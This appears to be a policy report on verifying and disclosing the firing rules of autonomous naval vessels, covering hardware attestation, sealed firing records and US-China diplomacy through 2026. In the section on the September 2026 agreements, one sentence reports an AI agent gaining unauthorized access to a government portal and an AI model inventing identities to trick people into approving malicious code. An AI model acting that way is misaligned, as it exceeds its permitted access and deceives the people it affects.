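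Most thinking on this problem comes from proposals for civilian AI agreements, which would let states check how others train and use large models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider data centres with thousands of chips. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with building checks into the chips, and note that many of the technologies they discuss do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attack.

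Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look at how rivals could trust a chip. The rivals could design it together and make each other justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Or each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two agreed. Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices. If they test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

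That works less well for a small fleet. If a navy had sabotaged the chips on 40 patrol vessels, testing at the same rate would have only a 4% chance of catching one. Inspectors would have to test about one chip in forty to bring that chance back to 63%, and some of those tests would destroy the chip.

Aarne and Petrie mention drones as a possible use but call the idea of binding rules in military hardware "quite speculative". They also leave open how to stop the owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. A patrol vessel spends most of its time in its owner's port, where nobody else would see the swap.

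### When the owner changes the software

Even a perfect inspection can be out of date within hours. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that an owner could upload software that allows autonomous attack soon after inspectors approve a version without it. He therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about detecting changes. He suggests a device that periodically hashes the software and broadcasts the result. Another option is a sensor that learns the normal pattern of electromagnetic radiation from a computer's circuits and raises an alarm when it changes. In a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But the pattern also shifts as circuits age, and power lines or radar jamming can disturb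 it, so a warship's surroundings could cause many false alarms. Neither device exists for weapons, and the owner would have to agree to install it.

Not every software change is suspicious, because navies have to fix security flaws quickly. A rule that froze all software for a year would leave vessels open to hackers. With separate zones, the owner could update its navigation software every week without changing the hash of the firing zone. If the firing zone had to change, the owner would first hand over a new commitment and state whether the declared rule was still in force. A model that keeps learning at sea would not fit this arrangement, because its hash would change whenever it learned something.

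The owner could still remove the monitoring device if it decided to abandon its promise. The rival would notice that the reports had stopped, but they would also stop if the vessel lost power or its radio failed.

### Sealed records, opened after a shot

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes enforcing a ban on fully autonomous weapons by proving, after an attack, that a person ordered it. The check comes after the attack because nobody can fully guarantee beforehand what a weapon will do.

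Under one proposal, the operator's console records the images on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. When the operator orders the weapon to fire, a "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, hashes this record and notes the time. It also sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs the moment of firing. The state keeps the records, and inspectors from a treaty organisation collect only the hashes. If somebody later disputes the attack, the state hands over the record and the inspectors check it against the hash. The console's time must be earlier than the weapon's, because otherwise the operator's command could not have caused the shot.

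Altmann's 2024 version would let states delay disclosure until the record no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much longer than a year. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote attacks. The scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. He also suggests it could serve as a confidence-building measure before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

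The patrol vessel may fire without an operator, so its record would have to contain different data, such as the sounds, radar contacts and images before the shot, the rule in force and the program's decision. If the vessel mistook a flare for gunfire, the record could support the owner's claim that the shot was an error. Waiting a year to release the record would make it useless in a crisis, but releasing all of it immediately would show the rival how good the vessel's sensors are. The North Korean scheme could avoid both problems if the vessel hashed each second of data from each sensor separately. The owner could then release ten seconds of sound and keep the radar data sealed.

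A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the vessel sealed it, but the owner could have fed the recorder a false signal before then. The owner could also refuse to open the record or say that it sank with the vessel. Two navies could agree beforehand to treat a missing record as evidence against its owner, although this would be unfair to an owner whose vessel really had sunk.

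### Choosing cryptography that lasts

Commitments, attestation and sealed records all depend on cryptography that must stay secure for years. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature algorithms in common use, and patrol vessels built now may still be in service when one exists. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand such a computer.

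Navies designing an attestation system now should use the post-quantum standards for its signatures. Anyone who broke the signature algorithm could forge a report that a vessel was running approved software. The designers should also make the algorithms replaceable, although inspectors would then have to check the replacement mechanism too.

Hash functions need a separate precaution because researchers have broken widely used ones before. They produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash, for example. An owner that could do this with two firing rules could commit to both with one code and later reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a hash function it trusts and that the two be combined so that the result stays secure as long as either function does. Changing an old declaration is harder than preparing a false pair, because the new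 file has to match a code the rival already holds. With a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a false pair and about 2²⁵⁶ to match an existing code. If a function came into doubt, the owner would usually still have time to commit to its old records again with a better one.

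## What rules and disclosures have been proposed?

Software checks are useful only after two navies have chosen rules worth checking. The broadest plan is the "international autonomous incidents agreement", which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre outlined for CNAS in 2021 as an idea for study, not a recommendation. It would adapt INCSEA to autonomous ships and aircraft. States would agree on how these systems behave near each other, give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and hold regular military talks, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress.

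Horowitz and Scharre also looked at prize law, which European states developed mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries. It governed warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade), whose captains acted largely on their own once at sea. The rules covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, and what happened to captured cargo and crews.

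Ideally, a state would hurt itself by breaking the rules. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives their comrades a reason to fight to the end. The patrol vessel's distance rule works a little like this. Once a navy has declared a limit of 500 metres, a warship's captain has grounds to treat the vessel as a threat at 200 metres, so breaking the rule puts the vessel in danger.

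Prize law also shows how such rules fail. In the First World War, a submarine could comply only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack. Submarines that ignored the law were very effective against shipping, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule for autonomous vessels would probably fail in the same way if navies regularly lost vessels by obeying it. Keeping 500 metres away is only a small disadvantage in peacetime, which is also when Horowitz, writing in 2026, expects an incidents agreement to work best.

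Advance notice of deployments would reveal where and when vessels will operate, but not how they are programmed. A rival could check part of the notice by observation, though it would miss some small boats. Navies may object because they use uncrewed boats partly to watch others unnoticed. A notice covering a large area for a month would reveal much less than one naming a route, and the rival's officers could still ask how the vessels will behave.

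Both American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security have proposed some form of notice. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run the dialogue since 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* suggested ways to rank the risks of military AI, and other members replied with their own measures. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wants each country to announce peacetime exercises with drone swarms and share the safety lessons afterwards. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member, suggests advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

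### Is "shoot second" stable?

A state can also declare a firing rule without an agreement. CNAS gave the example of a warning that an autonomous vehicle "will fire back defensively" if somebody fires at it. This warning only threatens retaliation, so a vessel that also shoots first would not contradict it. The shoot-second posture adds a promise that the patrol vessel will fire only if fired upon.

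If both navies make that promise and their vessels never misread anything, neither vessel fires. But a navy that suspects its rival of lying may still want to shoot first. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to fire, *L* the cost of a clash and *D* the value of the vessel. Assume that shooting first always saves the vessel. Shooting first then costs *L* for certain, while waiting costs *p* × (*L* + *D*) on average. Waiting is cheaper as long as

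*p* < *L* / (*L* + *D*)

If a clash would cost $500 million, as in the earlier example, the navy should wait unless it is more than 96% sure of an attack on a patrol vessel worth $20 million. For an autonomous warship worth $2 billion, the threshold is only 20%. Both thresholds fall if the navy believes war is coming anyway, because starting the clash then adds little to its losses. If *L* falls to $20 million, the threshold is 50% for the patrol vessel and 1% for the warship. A shoot-second promise is therefore much easier to believe for a cheap boat than for a valuable ship.

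Misreading is a problem even when both promises are sincere. Suppose each vessel wrongly detects fire from the other once in 10,000 close meetings. If two fleets that follow the rule have 200 such meetings a year, the chance that one vessel opens fire on another that did nothing is about 4% each year, and about one in three over ten years. The second vessel then returns fire, as its owner said it would. Both owners could open their records and honestly show that their programs had fired only in response to detected fire.

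Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms rarer, but a flare is both bright and loud, so it might fool a camera and a microphone together. The navies could also program each vessel to fire one burst and then withdraw, so that a false alarm would cause two bursts instead of a continuing fight. But an attacker who knew this rule would have only one burst to fear.

Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise to require human authorization for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one side's ship shadows the other's. The patrol vessel would break this promise if it returned fire automatically. If it misread a flare, it would need its operator's authorization before firing.

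But a rival could disarm the vessel by jamming its link, and could not tell from outside whether anybody had authorized a shot. The glass-box records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed would help establish this after an incident. In peacetime, a navy might accept that jamming would occasionally leave a boat defenceless, especially a cheap one with nobody aboard.

### Marking a vessel as autonomous

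CNAS also considered having vessels signal how autonomous they are with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Nearby ships could detect the signal but couldn't verify it. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath sends a believable signal, because the missiles are visible. A light that means "autonomous" is less believable because it is cheap to install and easy to switch off.

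Owners would also have reasons to lie. A navy might mark an autonomous vessel as remotely piloted so that rivals would let it come closer, or mark a remotely piloted vessel as autonomous so that rivals would fear an automatic response. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that using increasingly autonomous surface vessels for deception could be destabilizing in heavily militarized waters such as the South China Sea.

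An honest mark can be dangerous too if people misunderstand it. Suppose the patrol vessel shows a light meaning "remotely piloted" because an operator is steering, while the gun is set to return fire automatically. A frigate captain who trusts the light might fire a warning shot, expecting a person to recognise it, and the gun would shoot back. Without the light, the captain might have been more careful. CNAS points out that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. It cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and suggests that such a misunderstanding may also have contributed to a Patriot shooting down the US Navy F/A-18.

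Translation adds to the difficulty. Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue found that they needed parallel lists of AI terms, one written by each side. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) began to appear almost five years after the talks started, and the two sides were still adding terms in 2026. Two navies would need at least as much agreement before they could interpret a lamp the same way.

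A mark would be more useful if it showed what a vessel will do instead of how autonomous it is. A commitment such as "I will not come closer than 500 metres" means the same thing whether a person or software is steering, and the other ship can check it within minutes. CNAS also suggested making certain models known for certain behavior, just as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. That would work best where the hardware enforces the difference, since a software update could change the behavior of every vessel of a given model.

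### Closing an area

States could also keep autonomous systems out of places where an accident would be especially serious. CNAS mentions demilitarized zones, airliner routes, disputed waters, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. States could follow such a rule without revealing how their vessels work. But a rival would have trouble checking compliance because it usually cannot see which vessels are autonomous. A ban on all uncrewed vessels, or on visibly armed ones, would be easier to monitor.

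Areas where a clash is most likely are also the hardest to close, because a government that agrees to stay out may seem to give up its claim. For example, if the United States kept autonomous boats out of China's exclusive economic zone, Beijing could present this as acceptance of its claim to control foreign surveillance there. CNAS expects closed areas to work best where both sides already recognise the dispute and have an arrangement to keep their forces apart. A treaty can also state that it does not affect any country's claims, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty does.

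Shugart proposes a more modest version in which the United States and China would agree only on the types of area where uncrewed craft must be unarmed, because he doubts that either would accept permanent restrictions on named areas. Either military could then announce a specific area when tension rose. A temporary limit on weapons concedes less than a permanent ban on presence, and a rival can sometimes see whether a boat carries a gun. But the two sides would have to settle the details during a crisis.

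### Shugart's three steps

Most of these ideas need negotiation, which can use up trust instead of building it. Shugart's plan therefore starts with a declaration the United States can make alone, that it will apply CUES and the 2014 and 2015 US-China texts to uncrewed ships and aircraft as well. In its 2024 report, CNAS recommends coordinating this declaration with similar statements on CUES from other countries that have endorsed it, such as Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines.

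Shugart hopes an early declaration would set the terms of the debate and pressure China to follow. He admits that by moving first, the United States might also make China more suspicious. Bringing in other countries would not necessarily help, since most of those on CNAS's list are American allies. But China would not have to give up anything, and its navy could observe whether American drones followed the rules.

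Next, the two countries would make small changes to their existing texts so that these clearly cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Both would promise to follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the collision and aviation rules catch up. Only then would they attempt a fuller agreement, with several new measures:

- Each side would provide working radio frequencies so that crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with the other's uncrewed craft where feasible.
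- Neither would blind the sensors or disrupt the control links of the other's craft.
- A side that lost effective control of a craft would announce that it had "gone rogue".
- Neither would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.

The radio measure is easy to check, because a ship can call the frequency and see whether anyone answers. But a rival could jam the channel or send false messages over it, so it should be separate from the link that controls the vessel.

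An owner might hesitate to announce that its craft had gone rogue because a rival could use the announcement as an excuse to seize it. The order of Shugart's steps helps address this concern. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but this protection appears to exclude uncrewed warships. If the second step extended it to them, owners would have less reason to fear sending the signal. A rival still could not tell if an owner had lost control of its craft and not announced it.

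Most states would give up little now by making the nuclear promise. In 2021 CNAS knew of no country that had deployed a nuclear-armed uncrewed craft that returns to base, though Russia was developing the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A state that feared losing its other nuclear forces in a first strike might one day want such craft, because they could stay at sea or in the air for long periods. CNAS argued that such a state could reverse its promise later.

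The 2024 plan is stricter because neither side could suspend the nuclear promise. A rival could not check that promise by watching, but inspectors could check some craft in port with the neutron detectors they used under New START. Washington would have to relax its secrecy about which ships carry nuclear weapons to allow this.

The right to suspend the other measures weakens them, but it also lets a government suspend them openly instead of cheating, so its rival knows not to rely on them. CNAS warns that a state may treat a violation during a crisis as a reason to escalate, and that one broken measure can undermine the rest.

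### Sharing how weapons are tested

A state could also describe how it tests its autonomous weapons without revealing the results. CNAS compares this to legal reviews of new weapons. The United States encourages other countries to conduct these reviews but does not publish its own. Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange their testing principles and documents describing their procedures, but "not code".

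A written test procedure does not prove that anyone followed it. A rival would have to watch the tests to confirm that, and the vessel may still behave differently on patrol. Reading the procedure could still reveal gaps, such as a lack of tests with flares or in fog, and the rival's officers could ask the patrol vessel's owner to explain them.

The main objection to sharing good advice about testing is that it also helps a rival build better weapons. A more reliable Chinese drone is less likely to cause an accident in peacetime but more dangerous to American forces in a war. CNAS suggests sharing only general information about the testing process. Horowitz would prefer methods that improve safety without improving performance, and compares them to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. He says the equivalent for AI is unclear.

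Tests of restraint may be nearly safe for rivals to share. A method for checking that a vessel holds its fire when it sees a flare would do little to help the vessel hit a target. Sharing it would still carry some military risk, because a vessel that ignores flares is harder to distract, and a list of the flares tested would suggest which ones to try. Two navies could reduce that risk by exchanging the method and keeping the list secret.

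CNAS also considered joint civilian research on AI safety, modeled on the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. This would reveal less about weapons, but it wouldn't help an officer at sea predict how an autonomous boat nearby would behave.

### Proposals by Chinese authors

Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, has argued for an American-Chinese version of the Cold War measures since at least February 2020. In a *New York Times* article that month, he cited INCSEA as an example and included military AI among the subjects to cover. His *US and China should learn from the Cold War* calls for "verifiable confidence-building measures" and applies the idea to AI, cyber operations and space. He also notes that defence officials from both countries, meeting in October 2020 to discuss crisis communications, talked for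 the first time about a "crisis" rather than "accidents". Chan reports that a former Pentagon official who had handled military relations with China was sceptical of a later appeal by Zhou for a US-Soviet-style agreement.

Zhou's interest in verification is notable because Chinese governments have tended to want trust first. Xiao Qian, a Chinese member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, is closer to that position, writing that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". Xiao wants each country to define the areas where cooperation is impossible, stop expanding them, and begin with exchanges on less sensitive matters such as safety principles.

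Sun asks for more proof because, he says, the person supposedly in charge of a weapon may have only a formal or symbolic role. He argues that "the credibility and authenticity of that control must be demonstrable". He also wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a genuine malfunction from a hostile act. Sealed records like those described earlier could provide some of that evidence. None of these authors speaks for the Chinese government, but they show that at least some Chinese experts accept the need for checks.

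The dialogue's most recent proposals are less related to encounters between drones. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave American and Chinese views in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own.

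Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. One navy might say that a person controls the patrol vessel's gun because an officer approved the firing rule last month, while another might require an officer to approve each shot. With a shared definition, inspectors would know what to look for, although the definition would not prove that either navy was telling the truth.

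A study by Puscas for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treated the risks of military AI as a basis for confidence-building measures. In 2026 UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said the United States and China should discuss it. He considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, the South China Morning Post reported. A moratorium would restrict what states build, so it would be closer to arms control than to disclosure. Compliance would also be hard to verify if the thresholds concerned software.

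### A hotline, if somebody answers

Jiang's third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an AI system's action was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also recommends a dedicated channel because it finds that existing links lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience.

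Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer. According to AsiaOne, she points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A fight between two patrol boats could be over in minutes, before the leadership had decided.

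The two militaries could partly get around this by agreeing in advance on a few messages that a duty officer may send without approval, such as "our vessel fired without an order". Beijing would have to grant that authority beforehand. The side receiving a message would also need to know it was genuine. Kahl proposes agreed ways to verify text and voice messages, and a promise by both governments not to use AI to fake each other's communications.

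Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings based on experience with the 1998 maritime talks. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Politics often disrupted the maritime talks, so they are mixed evidence for this. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither includes verification or enforcement.

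None of the proposals involves a military revealing exact trigger thresholds or code. The table uses the four levels of disclosure from the beginning, and some of the checks are not in the original proposals.

| Proposal | Level of disclosure | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for autonomous vessels near other ships | Outer limit | Watching encounters |
| Notice of deployments | None of the four (places and dates only) | Patrols, though they miss small boats |
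| Promise to shoot second | Outer limit | Sealed records after a shot |
| Human authorization for every shot in routine encounters | Outer limit | Sealed records of the operator's command |
| Marking a vessel as autonomous | General principle | The mark is visible, but its truth is not |
| Area closed to armed uncrewed craft | Outer limit | Watching, if the weapons are visible |
| Working radio frequencies | None of the four (contact details only) | Calling the craft |
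| Signal for loss of control | Outer limit | Watching can confirm a signal but not reveal a missing one |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Outer limit | Radiation checks in port |
| Sharing test procedures | General principle | Witnessing tests |
| Shared definition of human control | General principle | No direct check, but it sets a standard for inspectors |
| Hotline | None of the four (an account after an incident) | Comparing the account with sealed records |

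## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have published policies for their own forces, endorsed general principles and agreed to hold talks. No two rival governments are publicly known to have told each other how a particular kind of autonomous system will behave.

### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed of these national policies is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

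Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Developers must test the weapons against realistic countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask its operator for instructions.

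The 2023 revision exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend deployed uncrewed vessels against equipment rather than people. An officer on a rival's frigate could infer from this that an American vessel like the patrol vessel may fire automatically in its own defence, but not what it would treat as an attack.

The original 2012 text also contained something close to a lost-link rule. If communications failed, a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that was designed to attack only operator-chosen targets was not to choose new ones by itself. The rule set a public outer limit on behavior, but a rival had no way to check whether weapons complied.

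Congress can check more about American autonomous weapons than a rival government can. American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, and to report periodically on the weapons it approves and deploys. The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI published language from its Pentagon contract that cited it. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without first asking Congress, Beijing or Moscow.

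### The 2023 declaration and the summits

In February 2023, the United States proposed similar principles to other countries in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

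They also promise to release "appropriate" information about how they are carrying out these measures, but each government decides what is appropriate. A state could keep this promise by publishing a single paragraph about its testing. It would not have to disclose the conditions under which its vessels open fire, and the declaration does not provide for inspectors.

That same month, the Netherlands held the first of a separate series of summits on military AI in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, joined a general call for responsible use. The hosts had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action".

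At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China did not. The declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. It also encourages states to share information about their national oversight where national security allows, which lets a government withhold anything it considers sensitive.

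The falling number of endorsements doesn't necessarily mean that governments cared less about the risks, since the texts became more specific and the American administration had changed. But the United States and China, whose drones are the most likely to meet in the western Pacific, both endorsed the short 2023 text, and neither endorsed one in 2026.

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

The clearest promise between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their official accounts of the meeting.

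The statement rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch, but it still allows a good deal of automation. The Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have complied, because it left the launch to officers in a bunker. A country could also comply if AI identified an incoming attack, estimated its size and recommended a response, and a president then had four minutes to approve it.

Neither side can check even the narrow promise, because an inspector would have to examine each country's most secret communications. The promise is still fairly believable because leaders have no obvious reason to want a machine to make this decision for them, whereas a navy has much stronger reasons to automate a patrol vessel's gun.

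### The road to Shenzhen

The Trump administration and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but they had announced few details by July, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

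After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts valued the new working groups.

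The American and Chinese announcements match closely, with two small differences. China's official list puts the next exchange "in November 2026", while the White House expected it "by November". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI, and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI". Governments that cannot agree on a name for the technology may also find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident involving it.

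Neither announcement defines "incident". The public debate at the time was mostly about commercial AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal and an Anthropic model that invented identities to trick real people into approving malicious code. If an uncrewed boat opened fire by mistake, a duty officer with a few minutes to send a message would need to know whether to use the same channel as for commercial incidents like these, the planned military one, or both.

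American and Chinese military officials continued their own talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American side reported agreement that "practical communication measures" were important and said the two sides had discussed additional channels (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The Chinese defence ministry stressed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026). Neither side mentioned autonomous systems.

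Disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Церковный (2026) in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. If so, Chinese secrecy was not the main obstacle at that point. The claim is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while their navies held their annual maritime talks in Shanghai. The navies reviewed how the existing rules for air and sea encounters had worked that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

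The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, and the only joint commitment it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer report in Chinese, adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation, along with energy and farm products.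 Neither report contains a military pledge.

None of this contradicts Bessent. Xi may have privately agreed to something that Beijing chose not to publish, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's broader remark. Either way, the evidence for a shared promise is weaker than in 2024, when both governments published the same commitment. If a Chinese vessel fired without human involvement, Washington could not cite a Chinese text that forbade it.

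No later text has settled the matter. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What is a "major" military action?

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the interview, and the three descriptions set different limits. The patrol vessel is a useful test of each because it returns fire without human approval.

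| Bessent's wording | Could the patrol vessel return fire by itself? |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | No, unless approving the firing rule in advance counts as involvement |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Yes, if a burst from one boat is not a major action |
| "No major military operation should be launched" without human involvement | Yes, because an officer sent the boat on patrol |

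"Involved" is as vague as "major". It could mean that a person chooses the target, or only that a person could have intervened and did not. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were involved, even though they followed the computer's recommendation.

A promise limited to "major" actions leaves out small encounters, which are most of the ones that disclosure is meant to make safer. In the growing exchange of fire described earlier, the patrol vessel first responds with 15 rounds, which few people would call a major action. People might not call the exchange major until sailors had died, and by then the boats would have fired several more bursts.

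The two governments would have to decide which shots need an operator's order before sealed records of those orders could settle a dispute about any of the three versions. Neither government has offered to keep such records for the other.

### Why Lonergan does not call this arms control

Lonergan assessed the September agreements in early November, two weeks before Shenzhen. The dialogue and the channel lack verification and enforcement, and they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between the two. She concludes that the agreements are not arms control and that it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures.

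By that standard, a channel can succeed without inspectors and without revealing any rule, as long as officials answer it.

Lonergan also explains why both countries might want to stop at this point. Both see AI as a source of military advantage, in tasks from analysing intelligence to finding targets, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Both also worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. A channel addresses some of that worry with almost no effect on their pursuit of military advantage, which a limit on autonomy would hinder.

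The Shenzhen understanding fits her description less well. If Bessent reported it correctly, the two presidents agreed to limit what their militaries may do. That is closer to arms control than a telephone line is. But without a text, definitions or any way to check compliance, it would be at most a statement of intentions.

### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The United States, China and Russia belong to it. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not require a state to disclose how a weapon behaves or to let anyone inspect it.

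In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether this would be a treaty. Drafts from 2025 would have states limit the targets, duration and area of an autonomous attack, and conduct legal reviews and tests. These measures are close to behavior rules, but each state would set its own limits and carry out its own reviews, and the drafts did not create an inspectorate.

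The group was to report to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Decisions require consensus, so any of the three large military powers can block a text on inspections. A new protocol would also bind only the states that join it.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that arranged further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one in late 2025.

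In a mid-2026 lecture in Beijing, UNIDIR's Robin Geiss said that countries broadly agreed on three principles: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). A state can accept all three without telling a rival anything about its own autonomous systems, which helps explain the broad agreement.

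### How the three powers talk about checking

The United States has often demanded verification of nuclear and chemical weapons, but its current government distrusts international rules on AI. In September 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

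But Trump also told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. Washington evidently does not object to verification in principle, but using AI to check whether others are obeying an existing ban is different from letting others check American AI.

Russia argues in the Geneva talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. That would leave inspectors with no common standard to apply. For example, a Russian officer could truthfully say that a vessel was under human control because somebody had set its patrol area, and an American inspector who disagreed would have no agreed text to cite in response.

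China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. This definition would exclude any weapon that somebody could switch off, including the patrol vessel as long as its control link worked.

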